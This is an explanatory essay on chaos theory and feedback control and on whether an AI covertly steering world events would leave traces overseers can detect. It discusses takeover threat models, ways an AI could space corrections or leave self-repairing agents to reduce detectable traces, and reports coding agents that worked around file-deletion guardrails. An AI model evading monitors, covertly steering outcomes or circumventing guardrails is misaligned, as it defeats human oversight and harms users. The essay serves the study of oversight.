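# Feedback in the control of chaotic systems, and what it implies for detecting an AI takeover

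## The argument from chaos to detection, and the terms it uses

Chaos theory is the branch of mathematics that studies systems in which small errors grow so fast that nobody can forecast the system's behavior for long. Control theory studies how to make a system behave as desired, usually by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. The two fields overlap because repeated small corrections may keep a system on a chosen course even when nobody can forecast it for long. This overlap is relevant to detecting an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It suggests that an AI secretly pursuing large effects would have to keep watching and acting, rather than just set events in motion, and that somebody might notice this activity.

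*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for the research group AI Impacts, retells a story that is the purest example of the kind of plan chaos seems to rule out. Someone keeps a very capable AI in a box, where it can affect the outside world only through conversation. The AI says one odd thing, which makes the listener take a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories ready to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson say they know the story only from conversation and have never found it in writing, and they doubt that many people's worries about AI depend on it.

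They reply that no intelligence, however great, could make the predictions such a plan needs, because the chain of events depends on chaotic systems at several points. This objection rules out only the single-sentence plan. On the same page they remark that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, provided they adjust their inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty. So an intelligence that used a new sentence each day, chosen after seeing what the last one did, might succeed where a single sentence would fail.

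### Chaos, and two kinds of control

A chaotic system is not a random one. It follows definite rules, and two copies that started in exactly the same state would do the same thing for ever. Science News Explores' *What is chaos theory?* contrasts it with a ball rolling down a hill: anyone who knows the ball's mass and the hill's height and slope can say how fast and how far it will roll, and a slightly wrong slope gives a slightly wrong answer. In a chaotic system a slightly wrong starting state gives, after a while, a completely wrong answer. If *d*₀ is the initial error, the error at a later time *t* is on average about

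*d*(*t*) ≈ *d*₀ e^(λ*t*)

for as long as it remains small. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold; ten Lyapunov times multiply it by about 22,000. A forecaster who can live with an error of size Δ therefore has until roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/*d*₀) before the forecast becomes useless, and this limit is the prediction horizon.

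Chaos requires that the motion stay within bounds, as the weather does, as well as that small differences grow exponentially. Two savings accounts with different balances and the same interest rate drift apart exponentially, but they are easy to forecast. In a chaotic system, the error grows until the forecast is no better than a random draw from what usually happens. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts that point at about ten days for weather, after which the big simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

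Lyapunov times differ enormously between chaotic systems. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites an experiment on coupled guinea pig neurons in which the uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, and measurements of human brains during epileptic seizures in which it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Convection in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but Heninger and Johnson guess that its Lyapunov time is tens of millions of years, so the chaos wouldn't interfere with anyone's plans. To argue from chaos to how often a controller must act, we therefore need to know the system's Lyapunov time as well as that it is chaotic.

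A toaster with a timer uses open-loop control. If someone sets it for two minutes, it heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. A thermostat uses closed-loop control, also called feedback control. It measures the room's temperature, switches the boiler on or off, and measures again. The thermometer is its sensor, and the boiler is its actuator. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay that applies this distinction to AI, notes that an open-loop system can carry out a plan but cannot change it in response to the results, and that no system in the physical world is perfectly open-loop.

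An AI's sensor can be a news feed or a user who types in what happened yesterday, and its actuator can be a bank transfer or an employee who follows its advice. The listener in the story is an actuator. If they come back the next day and talk about their week, they are also a sensor, which closes the feedback loop.

*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) is an essay on keeping AI systems to their intended goals while they improve themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). It uses a parable to show how much the choice of loop matters. In the parable, characters offer proofs that spaceflight is impossible because any uncertainty about the launch must grow exponentially until the rocket misses every destination. Real space agencies put sensors and actuators on the rocket and correct its course in flight, rather than fixing the launch angle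 to a billionth of a degree.

To *steer* a system is to bring about a chosen outcome, which is much more than changing the outcome. In a chaotic system, a small action is enough to change the outcome. The AI's odd remark would alter the weather some months later, as would a cough, but the remark would not let the AI choose the weather.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the whole inference runs as follows.

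1. An AI's large effects on the world pass through chaotic systems.
2. In a chaotic system, a plan without feedback soon fails.
3. The AI must therefore keep measuring and acting for as long as it means to hold its course.
4. Continued measuring and acting leaves traces.
5. Overseers, meaning the people and institutions responsible for monitoring the AI, can read those traces.

Step 3 assumes more than it seems to. Steps 1 and 2, if true, show that something must supply feedback, but not that the AI must. A company with its own managers, or a program that repairs itself, could keep measuring and correcting after the AI that set it up had stopped acting. Whether an overseer could see the feedback, whoever supplies it, is a separate question that chaos theory does not directly answer.

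No published work seems to set out all five steps together. The first three can be traced to particular authors, but hardly any authors present the last two as consequences of chaos.

### Where the first three steps come from

Most of the material for steps 1 to 3 comes from the investigation that Heninger and Johnson published in 2023, which consists of a long report, two wiki pages and three blog posts. They were studying whether there are limits to what intelligence can do, rather than how to detect an AI takeover. They concluded that there are some, because no amount of thinking can recover information that chaos has destroyed. The wiki page on AI safety arguments covers the debates that this might affect, including how far an AI could surpass humans, whether a computer could emulate a brain and how easily a machine could manipulate people, but it has no entry on detecting a takeover.

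For step 1, AI Impacts lists several candidate systems. There is little doubt that the weather and solar storms are chaotic. Food webs, traffic, financial markets and human brains are probably chaotic in some conditions, but they have so many variables that it is hard to tell chaos from noise. The same pages also give good reasons to doubt the step. Engineers build computers so that each bit stays either 0 or 1, which shields everything that runs on them from microscopic disturbances. Heninger and Johnson also observe that anyone who plans has a motive to reduce the chaos in their surroundings, because a more predictable world is easier to plan in. An AI would have that motive too. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post written against arguments of this kind, adds that showing a takeover must run into chaos would require ruling out every way of avoiding or altering the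 chaotic systems. Nobody has done that, and it is hard to see how anybody could.

Step 2 is much better supported, because it is a standard consequence of a positive Lyapunov exponent. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works it through for a ball moving among three disks. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, states it for AI agents in general: an agent that observes a chaotic system with finite precision has a finite prediction horizon. Ganguly applies the known bound to machines and does not claim a new one.

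Critics found an exception to step 2. A double pendulum is a standard example of chaos, but a motor that shakes it fast enough will hold it in a predictable upright position. The motor takes no measurements, so this is open-loop control. It works because the shaking makes the system no longer chaotic. Step 2 should therefore say that a plan without feedback fails *while the system remains chaotic*. The motor does have to keep running, so of the two things step 3 requires, measuring and acting, only acting is still needed here.

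AI Impacts comes closest to stating step 3. Section 8 of its report *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability* covers what makes a chaotic system controllable, and *Chaos in Humans* summarizes the condition. The controller must be able to feed in a signal of the same kind as the disturbances the chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the Lyapunov time, before the path has strayed too far. Controlling a brain would take more than one input a second, some delivered with microscopic precision inside the skull, and Heninger and Johnson conclude that nobody could control a brain completely. When a controller cannot meet the condition, it cannot steer the system, so there is no steering to detect.

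Commenters debated step 3 under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been a topic. One proposed that chaotic systems are better described as "steerable systems", because somebody who knows the dynamics and the present state can move them to a chosen future state with "arbitrarily weak influence". Another objected that anyone who knew the dynamics and the state precisely could simply predict the system, so when a system is unpredictable in practice, people don't know those things. The first commenter then refined the claim, saying that finite precision gives a finite prediction horizon if nobody steers the system, but that someone with even a tiny influence can largely control it, as far ahead as they like, with some finite precision of measurement and modelling.

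In the reply that matters for detection, a commenter agreed, but "only with ongoing intervention", and said that a chaotic system stops doing what you told it to once you lose the connection to it. A later comment added that other controllers with tighter feedback loops could cancel a clever intervention with much less intelligence, unless the intervener left a self-repairing agent in the system.

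I read these two positions as compatible. Influence can be weak if it is repeated, and it has to be repeated because its intended effect on the system does not last. This both helps and hinders an overseer, since the property that forces the AI to stay in contact with the system also allows each contact to be very small.

A commenter in the same thread described a practical use of step 3 other than detection. If an AI could not leave a lasting mark on a person and had to keep intervening because the person's mind is chaotic, which the commenter called a big if, then a nature retreat would be enough to clear the influence, because it would break the feedback loop whether or not anyone had noticed it.

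*The control problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches step 3 by a different argument. It starts from the premise that an AI's hardware can never measure all of the AI's interactions with the world, and concludes that the AI will have to run detection and correction loops to keep its internal models from diverging from outside events. The essay presents this as a difficulty for anyone who hopes to guarantee an AI's behaviour, and does not suggest that it helps overseers.

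### Steps 4 and 5: an inference with little literature

On the forum, a comment under *You can't predict a game of pinball* comes closest to anticipating the last two steps. The commenter argued that an AI cannot make a bioweapon or nanotechnology without the necessary information and actuators, so people can control it by monitoring its access to them, even if they don't understand the AI itself. This argument supports limiting what an AI gets more than it supports examining the traces it leaves. Another commenter replied that the AI only needs to beat humans, not physics, and that people are already giving AI systems as much as they can.

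Another comment in that discussion raises a problem for step 4, which is that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that acts very fast can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes. Conversely, an AI with better forecasts or stronger actuators could space its corrections further apart, within the limits of the prediction horizon, and leave fewer traces.

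The published case for detection does not rely on chaos. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and asked what traces an AI outside human control would leave that people without special access could see. They argue that an AI that has escaped its developer needs computing power, network connections and money, and that each of these generates records. They list 12 kinds of observable trace, including conversation transcripts that users post online and network traffic to the companies that run large models, and judge detection from open sources "partially feasible".

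They acknowledge that the earlier literature is thin and that, in June 2026, they had no confirmed incident on which to test their framework. They find that open sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records are in the private logs of AI companies and cloud providers. Their second scenario is even harder for step 5. In it, an institution gives an AI legitimate access to, say, its procurement and logistics, and the AI drifts from what its operators intended. Because the AI's job is to measure and act all day, the activity that step 3 predicts is not by itself a sign of lost control.

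Some detection already happens. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents in open sources, describes coding agents that worked around guardrails against deleting files, causing the loss of important files. This supports a modest form of step 5, since outsiders found the traces. It doesn't support the argument from chaos, because deleting a file doesn't require a long series of corrections.

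Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces. The one most like the prediction of step 3 is continuous activity at a pace no human keeps, such as bursts of code contributions that run for days. They rate its value for detection as low because it is easy to mimic, and none of the other 11 gets that rating.

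## How long a plan stays on course without new measurements

While an error in a chaotic system is still tiny, each moment multiplies it by a factor that does not depend on its size, which is why it grows exponentially, at the average rate λ. The prediction horizon is the time it takes to grow from its initial size *d*₀ to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/*d*₀)

A plan made in advance depends on a forecast of what the system will do, so without new measurements it stays on course for about as long as that forecast stays accurate.

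Better measurements lengthen the horizon only a little. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that the horizon depends almost entirely on λ, because Δ and *d*₀ appear only inside the logarithm. A measurement ten times as accurate adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however accurate the old one was. To double the horizon, the forecaster has to square Δ/*d*₀. If an initial error of a thousandth of the tolerance gives a horizon of one week, two weeks require an error of a millionth of the tolerance, and four weeks require a trillionth.

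### A worked example: the logistic map

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. In its best-known chaotic form it is

*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Starting from 0.3, the map 4*x*(1 − *x*) gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. If we write *x* as sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Errors in *x* also double per step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. In a single step, an error shrinks when *x* is close to ½ and nearly quadruples when *x* is close to 0 or 1.

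| Steps | Typical error, starting from 10⁻⁶ | Typical error, starting from 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | about 1 (forecast useless) | 0.001 |
| 25 | useless | 0.03 |
| 30 | useless | about 1 (forecast useless) |

The thousandfold better measurement adds ten steps, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more. In the table, the first forecast is still only about 3% off after 15 of its 20 useful steps, so a plan can seem to be going well until shortly before it fails.

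Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, ran into this kind of growth in 1961, as AIP's *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024) recounts. To repeat part of a computer weather simulation, he typed in numbers from a printout. The computer worked to six decimal places, but the printout gave only three digits. After about a month of simulated time, the weather in the second run was completely different from that in the first.

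### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculates the horizon for a ball bouncing among three round disks at the top of a pinball table. ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook, uses this game to introduce chaos. In Heninger's version, each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between neighbouring disks is 5 cm.

Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *db* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface directions differ by a small angle *d*θ, which is at least *db*/*R*. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so after the bounce the two paths diverge at an angle of 2*d*θ. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2*L* *d*θ apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies their separation by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5.

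Twelve bounces multiply the distance between the balls by 5¹², or about 244 million. If the balls start 10⁻¹⁰ m apart, roughly the width of an atom, they end up 2.4 cm apart. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other misses it.

The calculation assumes a flat, frictionless board and bounces that lose no energy, so the ball's speed is constant. It also assumes that the ball's initial velocity is known exactly and only its position is uncertain. It ignores the angle at which the two paths are already diverging when they reach the next disk, and the extra spread from glancing hits. Heninger chose these simplifications to make the ball easier to predict, so a real game should become unpredictable sooner.

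I am less convinced by Heninger's claim that nobody could be more precise than an atom's width. It rests on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the law of quantum mechanics by which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, this trade-off only starts to matter at around 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. Heat and rough surfaces would limit a player's precision long before that. But the error hardly affects the conclusion, because ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces, raising the limit from 12 to about 22.

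By the same arithmetic, even a large advantage in measurement helps little here. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. Making the camera a million times more precise, to the width of an atom, adds about nine bounces. Critics have disputed what this implies about the limits of intelligence, partly because good players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board.

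### Weather, where smaller errors grow faster

Before they had a theory of chaos, meteorologists had estimated how far ahead the weather could be forecast. Philip Thompson, an early computer forecaster, estimated in 1956 that accurate forecasts would never reach more than about two weeks ahead. Ten years later, Jule Charney and colleagues reported a global model in which errors doubled every five days, and extrapolated from it to a limit of, again, about two weeks.

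The horizon formula suggests that such a limit is only a practical one, since better instruments would always add a few more days. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why the atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. The formula treats λ as a constant, but in the atmosphere errors double faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position of a large storm system double in about three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. Small errors therefore spread quickly to larger scales.

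Palmer illustrates the consequence with a model that forecasts storm systems seven days ahead and whose only fault is that it cannot represent anything smaller than its grid boxes. Halving the size of the boxes removes some of the error, but what remains is at a smaller scale, where errors grow, say, twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

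7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely many improvements to the initial measurements would not extend a weather forecast past 14 days. Palmer calls this limit the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, where a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. Lorenz described the effect in 1969, but his more famous 1963 equations do not have it.

The horizon formula can be adapted to cover both cases. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a growth rate λ(δ) that depends on the current size δ of the error. The horizon is then the sum of the times the error spends at each size on its way from *d*₀ to Δ:

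*T* = ∫ d(ln δ)/λ(δ)

If λ is constant, the integral reduces to the old formula. For fully developed turbulence, *Predictability in the large* finds that λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ², so an error a tenth as large grows a hundred times as fast. If λ(δ) = *A*/δ², where *A* is a constant, the integral is (Δ² − *d*₀²)/2*A*. As the initial error *d*₀ shrinks to zero, the horizon approaches Δ²/2*A* but never exceeds it.

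Better measurement can still extend this limit by minute amounts, because the growth rate of errors in a real fluid stops rising once they are small enough. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that the exact equations of fluid flow have a finite horizon. The evidence that the atmosphere has one comes mainly from simulations.

Selz and Craig ran one of the clearest of these experiments in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They started ICON, a physics-based weather model, with ten sizes of initial error, ranging from the typical error in current forecasts down to a thousandth of it. For each size, they ran five slightly different forecasts and timed how long these took to drift apart by a set amount. The horizon lengthened steadily as they cut the initial error to about a tenth of today's, which matches the simple formula. Below that, the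 gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days.

The figure depends on how much drift one accepts, and all the runs began from the weather of a single day in June 2021. Other physics-based simulations give somewhat longer limits, around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Today's forecasts fall short of all these limits because their initial errors are still too large for the butterfly effect to matter much.

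### What AI weather models add

AI models now forecast the weather up to about two weeks ahead better than the best physics-based models on many measures, and with far less computation. But they mostly fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, so their accuracy is not evidence that they have overcome it.

Selz and Craig tested six of these models. Some behaved as if better measurement could extend a forecast indefinitely. In others, tiny errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared when the researchers switched to a different type of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, studied four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors moved from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early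 growth at small scales well.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the skill and the failure to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small ones. In a simplified system with fast and slow variables, an AI model trained only on the slow ones had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true value.

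Pangu-Weather, an AI model that comes in versions with different time steps, shows a similar trade-off. The version that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The hourly version showed something like one, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may come from running the network 24 times as often, since each run adds its own error.

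An AI model can make excellent forecasts and still give a poor estimate of how far ahead forecasting is possible. A planner who tested small changes in such a model might conclude that a slightly better measurement would keep the plan on course for weeks longer than it really would.

One result seemed to show that the atmosphere is more predictable than physicists thought. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for the starting state from which the model would best reproduce the weather that followed. These states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of cases that they optimised over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill to 33 days. Vonich and Hakim argued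 that such starting states could hardly exist if small errors ruined every forecast after two weeks.

But the search used the later weather to find the starting state, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The adjusted states also cut the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather. So part of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting the recorded weather.

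Vonich and Hakim cast doubt on their own earlier interpretation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026). This time they used the later weather to adjust the model instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by almost as much. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 30-day skill was a real property of the atmosphere and how much was overfitting, in which the adjustments were tuned to the particular weather they were meant to reproduce. So the best-supported limit for forecasting day-to-day weather remains about two weeks. Even if the true limit were a month, a plan that depended on the weather would need new measurements after a month.

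### What a single push can do

Because small differences grow in a chaotic system, a small push can have a large effect. Suppose someone measures the state of a system with error η, pushes it once by an amount ε, and then leaves it alone. After a time *T*, the push has changed the outcome by about εe^(λ*T*). The measurement error has also grown, to about ηe^(λ*T*), and they cannot predict the outcome more accurately than that.

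If the pusher wants to move the outcome by a distance *D* and land within Δ of a target, the push needs enough time to grow, but the error must not have too much. Both conditions hold only when

(1/λ) ln(*D*/ε) ≤ *T* ≤ (1/λ) ln(Δ/η).

The right-hand side is the prediction horizon, with the measurement error as the initial error. A suitable *T* exists only if ε/η is at least *D*/Δ. For example, choosing among a hundred distinguishable outcomes arranged in a line requires a push at least about a hundred times the measurement error. Chaos lets someone steer a system with a very small push, but only if their measurement error is even smaller. Any inaccuracy in the push counts as part of η.

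As an example from the table for the logistic map, suppose the measurement error is 10⁻⁹ and the largest available push is 10⁻⁶. After ten steps, the push can move *x* by only about 0.001. After 20 steps, it can send *x* to within about 0.001 of almost any chosen value. After 25 steps, it can only bring *x* to within about 0.03 of that value, and after 30 steps it gives no control over where *x* ends up.

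In pinball with three disks, the ball can go from any disk to either of the other two, so it can take 4,096 different routes over 12 bounces. A player who could aim to within an atom's width could, at best, choose any of these routes. With an accuracy of a tenth of a millimetre, the player can plan only about three bounces and so choose among eight routes.

Beyond the horizon, the push still changes the outcome, but the pusher can't steer it. By then the system could be almost anywhere in its usual range, and the pusher can't know which push would lead to which result. The chance of hitting a particular target is about the same as if nobody had pushed. Lorenz asked in 1972 whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. If it can, another flap could just as well prevent one. Nobody could tell in advance which flap would do which, or even afterwards, because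 they would have to work out what the weather would have been without the flap.

The horizon limits control over a system's exact path, not over its averages. No one can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A push large enough to shift the averages can therefore have predictable effects long after the horizon.

A long series of pushes, all planned at the start, usually does no better than a single one. None of the pushes reduces the error that has been growing since the first measurement, so by the time the later ones arrive, the system is no longer where the plan assumed it would be. The exception is a series of pushes that stops errors from growing, as when a motor keeps a double pendulum upright by shaking it.

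## How small repeated corrections hold a chaotic system

A single push cannot steer a chaotic system for long, because the error in estimating the system's state grows. A new measurement reduces that error, and a second push can then correct any deviation since the first.

### Catching the system near an orbit

The best-known method comes from *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990). It relies on the fact that a chaotic attractor, the set of states on which the system's motion settles, typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are repeating motions that the system could follow exactly but leaves after the slightest disturbance. A chaotic system sooner or later comes close to each of them, follows it for a while and drifts off again. The method starts controlling the system during one of these visits.

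1. Record the system for some time and look for stretches in which it nearly repeats itself. These reveal the unstable periodic orbits. Choose the one with the most useful behaviour.
2. Work out from the recordings how fast the system leaves that orbit. Then change some adjustable setting slightly, such as a voltage or a magnetic field, and see how far the orbit shifts.
3. Wait until the system happens to come near the orbit.
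4. Measure how far off it is, and change the setting by just enough to bring it back by the next pass.
5. On the next pass, measure and correct again, and carry on for as long as the orbit should last.

In a system with several variables, a deviation usually shrinks by itself in some directions and grows in others, so the controller only has to cancel the growing part.

Ott and colleagues' method does not require knowing the system's equations. Readings of one quantity at several successive moments can replace measurements of the full state. But someone has to observe the system and experiment on it before control can start.

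They also argued that chaos can be an advantage. If a machine runs in a stable cycle, a small change to its settings only alters that cycle slightly. A chaotic machine has many different orbits, and the operator can switch between them by stopping the corrections that hold it on one and waiting for it to pass near another.

### The arithmetic of one correction

The logistic map from the previous section becomes a simple test case if the number 4 in it is replaced by an adjustable setting *r*:

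*x* → *rx*(1 − *x*)

At *r* = 3.9 the map is chaotic. Its simplest unstable periodic orbit is a single point, *x*\* = 1 − 1/*r* ≈ 0.7436, which the map sends to itself. Each step multiplies a small deviation from this point by 2 − *r* = −1.9, so *x* jumps to the other side of the point and lands almost twice as far away. Raising *r* by δ*r* raises the next value of *x* by *x*\*(1 − *x*\*)δ*r*, or about 0.191δ*r*. If *x* is now off by *d*, the next deviation will therefore be about

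−1.9*d* + 0.191δ*r*,

and this is zero when δ*r* ≈ 9.97*d*. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, give the general formula for this map, which also works for longer orbits, such as one that alternates between two values.

If the controller may change *r* by at most 0.05, it can cancel deviations of up to 0.05/9.97, or about 0.005. When the deviation is larger, the controller leaves *r* alone and waits. The map comes within this range roughly once in a hundred steps, and Boccaletti and colleagues show that halving the permitted change in *r* doubles the average wait.

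Suppose *x* arrives 0.003 above the point. Without a correction, its next value would be 0.0057 below the point, outside the window. The controller raises *r* by 0.03, so *x* lands within 0.0001 of the point. The next correction is smaller than 0.001, and the one after that is smaller than a millionth.

In practice the corrections stop shrinking once they are comparable to the measurement errors. A controller that measures *x* to within 10⁻⁶ will keep changing *r* by up to about 0.00003, less than a thousandth of the largest change it is allowed to make. The size of these corrections depends on the noise in the system and its sensor, and hardly at all on how widely the system would swing without them.

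Larger random disturbances can push the system too far from its target for the controller to correct. Ott and colleagues simulated this with the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. The system stayed near the target most of the time but occasionally burst away, wandered chaotically, and settled again when it next came close enough for the controller to work. The bursts were rarer with less noise. Loss of control is therefore often temporary, provided the controller is still operating when the system returns.

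### How long the controller can look away

If measurement stops, nothing holds the remaining error down. In the example, an error of 10⁻⁶ grows to 0.0042 in 13 steps, which is still inside the window. One step later it is 0.0080, and the permitted change in *r* is too small to bring *x* back. For a measurement error η and a window that extends a distance *w* on either side of the target, the longest gap between corrections is about

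*T* = (1/λ) ln(*w*/η).

This is the formula for the prediction horizon, with the window as the largest acceptable error. Here λ is the rate at which errors grow near the chosen orbit (ln 1.9, or 0.64 per step), not the average rate over the whole attractor.

To wait the full 13 steps between corrections, the controller has to calculate each correction from the map itself. The rule δ*r* ≈ 9.97*d* treats the map as a straight line, which leaves a small error that grows until the next correction. A controller using this rule has to act about every eight steps.

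Corrections must therefore recur within the horizon, but they can be intermittent. Near this point the Lyapunov time is only 1.6 steps, and the gap between corrections can be about eight times as long. AI Impacts' condition for controlling a chaotic system would require a correction every Lyapunov time, which is more often than necessary here.

In *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem*, Brook, Bramburger and colleagues (2025) simulated a spacecraft on a halo orbit, a looping path near the Moon that takes about 13.6 days to complete. Each loop multiplies a small deviation by about 480, so the Lyapunov time is a little over two days. The controller fired the thrusters once per loop and held the spacecraft on the path for more than 90 loops, or over three years. Over the first 32 loops, the thrusters' changes to its speed totalled about three millionths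 of a metre per second.

A real spacecraft would need much larger pushes, because the simulation assumed a perfectly circular orbit for the Moon, no outside disturbances, and thrusters that could deliver any push, however small. But the timing is still informative, because the controller acted only about once every six Lyapunov times.

Brook and colleagues also found that the amount of push needed depends heavily on its direction. On another orbit, they lined up the pushes with the direction in which deviations die out by themselves, which cut the total push over 14 loops nearly eightyfold.

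### What delay costs

Any delay between measuring and acting uses up part of the permitted gap. *Poincaré-based control of delayed measured systems* (Claussen, 2007) divides the delay into the time to measure, the time to calculate a correction, and the time the system takes to respond. If a reading of the logistic map arrives five steps late, its error has already grown about 25-fold, and the controller has eight of its 13 steps left.

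A controller that treats old readings as current does much worse. Claussen shows that the unmodified method fails if readings are τ steps old and each step multiplies deviations by 1 + 1/τ or more. The limit is 2 for a one-step delay and 1.5 for a two-step delay. At *r* = 3.9 the factor is 1.9, so the method barely works with a one-step delay and cannot work with a two-step delay. Without delay, deviations shrink if the correction is between 4.7 and 15.2 times the measured deviation. With a one-step delay, the multiplier must have the opposite sign and a size between 4.7 and 5.2, and even the best choice shrinks deviations by only about 5% per step.

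The controller can compensate by using the old reading and a record of its own recent corrections to predict where the system should be now. Claussen shows that this removes the limit in principle, as long as deviations stay small. Prediction does not remove the error that has grown since the reading, so the total allowance of 13 steps remains.

### Feedback that compares the present with the past

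In 1992 the physicist Kestutis Pyragas proposed a method that does not require the controller to know where the orbit is, only how long it takes to repeat. The controller applies a force

*F*(*t*) = *K*[*y*(*t* − τ) − *y*(*t*)],

where *y* is a measured quantity, *K* sets the strength of the force, and τ is now the period of the desired orbit. On that orbit, *y* always has the same value as it had one period earlier, so the force is zero. When the system strays, the two values differ and the force pushes it back. *Experimental control of chaos by variable and distributed delay feedback* (2012) calls this property noninvasiveness.

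A controller whose force has fallen to zero must still compare the system's current state with its past state, because every new disturbance requires another push.

The method is simple but works for fewer orbits. Applied to the logistic map, with *x* in place of *y* and a period of one step, it can hold the fixed point if each step multiplies deviations by a number between −1 and −3. It works at −1.9 but not at +1.9, whatever the value of *K*. The force vanishes whenever *x* stops changing, even away from the fixed point, so it cannot reverse a deviation that keeps growing on the same side. *On the Mechanism of Time-Delayed Feedback Control* reports that success in continuous systems similarly depends on how nearby paths revolve around the orbit, and a circuit experiment supports this.

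The comparison needs a deliberate delay of exactly one period, but any further lag in applying the force is a problem here too. *Control of unstable steady states by extended time-delayed feedback* (2007) finds that a longer lag narrows the range of settings that work.

### Getting to the target sooner

A controller that uses only small pushes may wait a long time for the system to come near its target. Targeting shortens the wait by letting the chaos amplify a well-chosen push. In the logistic example, changing *r* by up to 0.05 moves the next *x* by about 0.01 at most. The map then stretches this range of reachable values until, after about eight steps, it covers most of the attractor. Some first push will therefore bring *x* to the fixed point in fewer than ten steps, compared with an average wait of about a hundred.

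Errors grow along with the push, so in practice the controller measures the system again on the way and makes small corrections. Boccaletti and colleagues report that efficient targeting can cut the waiting time by orders of magnitude.

*Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) first showed this in the laboratory. The experimenters rapidly directed a chaotic system from an arbitrary starting state to one they chose. Space agencies use the same sensitivity to save fuel. NASA's Genesis mission, for example, moved between unstable orbits and carried only 5% of its mass as fuel (Brook and colleagues).

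### Control in the laboratory

The first experimental test of the 1990 method came within months. William Ditto, Mark Spano and S. N. Rauseo used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness changes with the magnetic field around it. In an oscillating field, the strip bends back and forth chaotically. By slightly adjusting the field, they made it repeat the same motion every cycle or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will. They had no equations for the ribbon and worked only from measurements.

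Boccaletti and colleagues list later successes with lasers, a chemical reaction, a loop of convecting fluid and a rabbit's heart. In the heart experiment, researchers used a drug to make the heart muscle beat irregularly, then gave it electrical stimuli at times calculated from its recent beats. The beating became periodic.

These experiments show that the method works despite real noise and imperfect knowledge, but the systems were small or had only a few important variables. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control patterns spread out in space, such as turbulence or the disordered activity of a fibrillating heart. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that anyone could control an economy or the weather this way.

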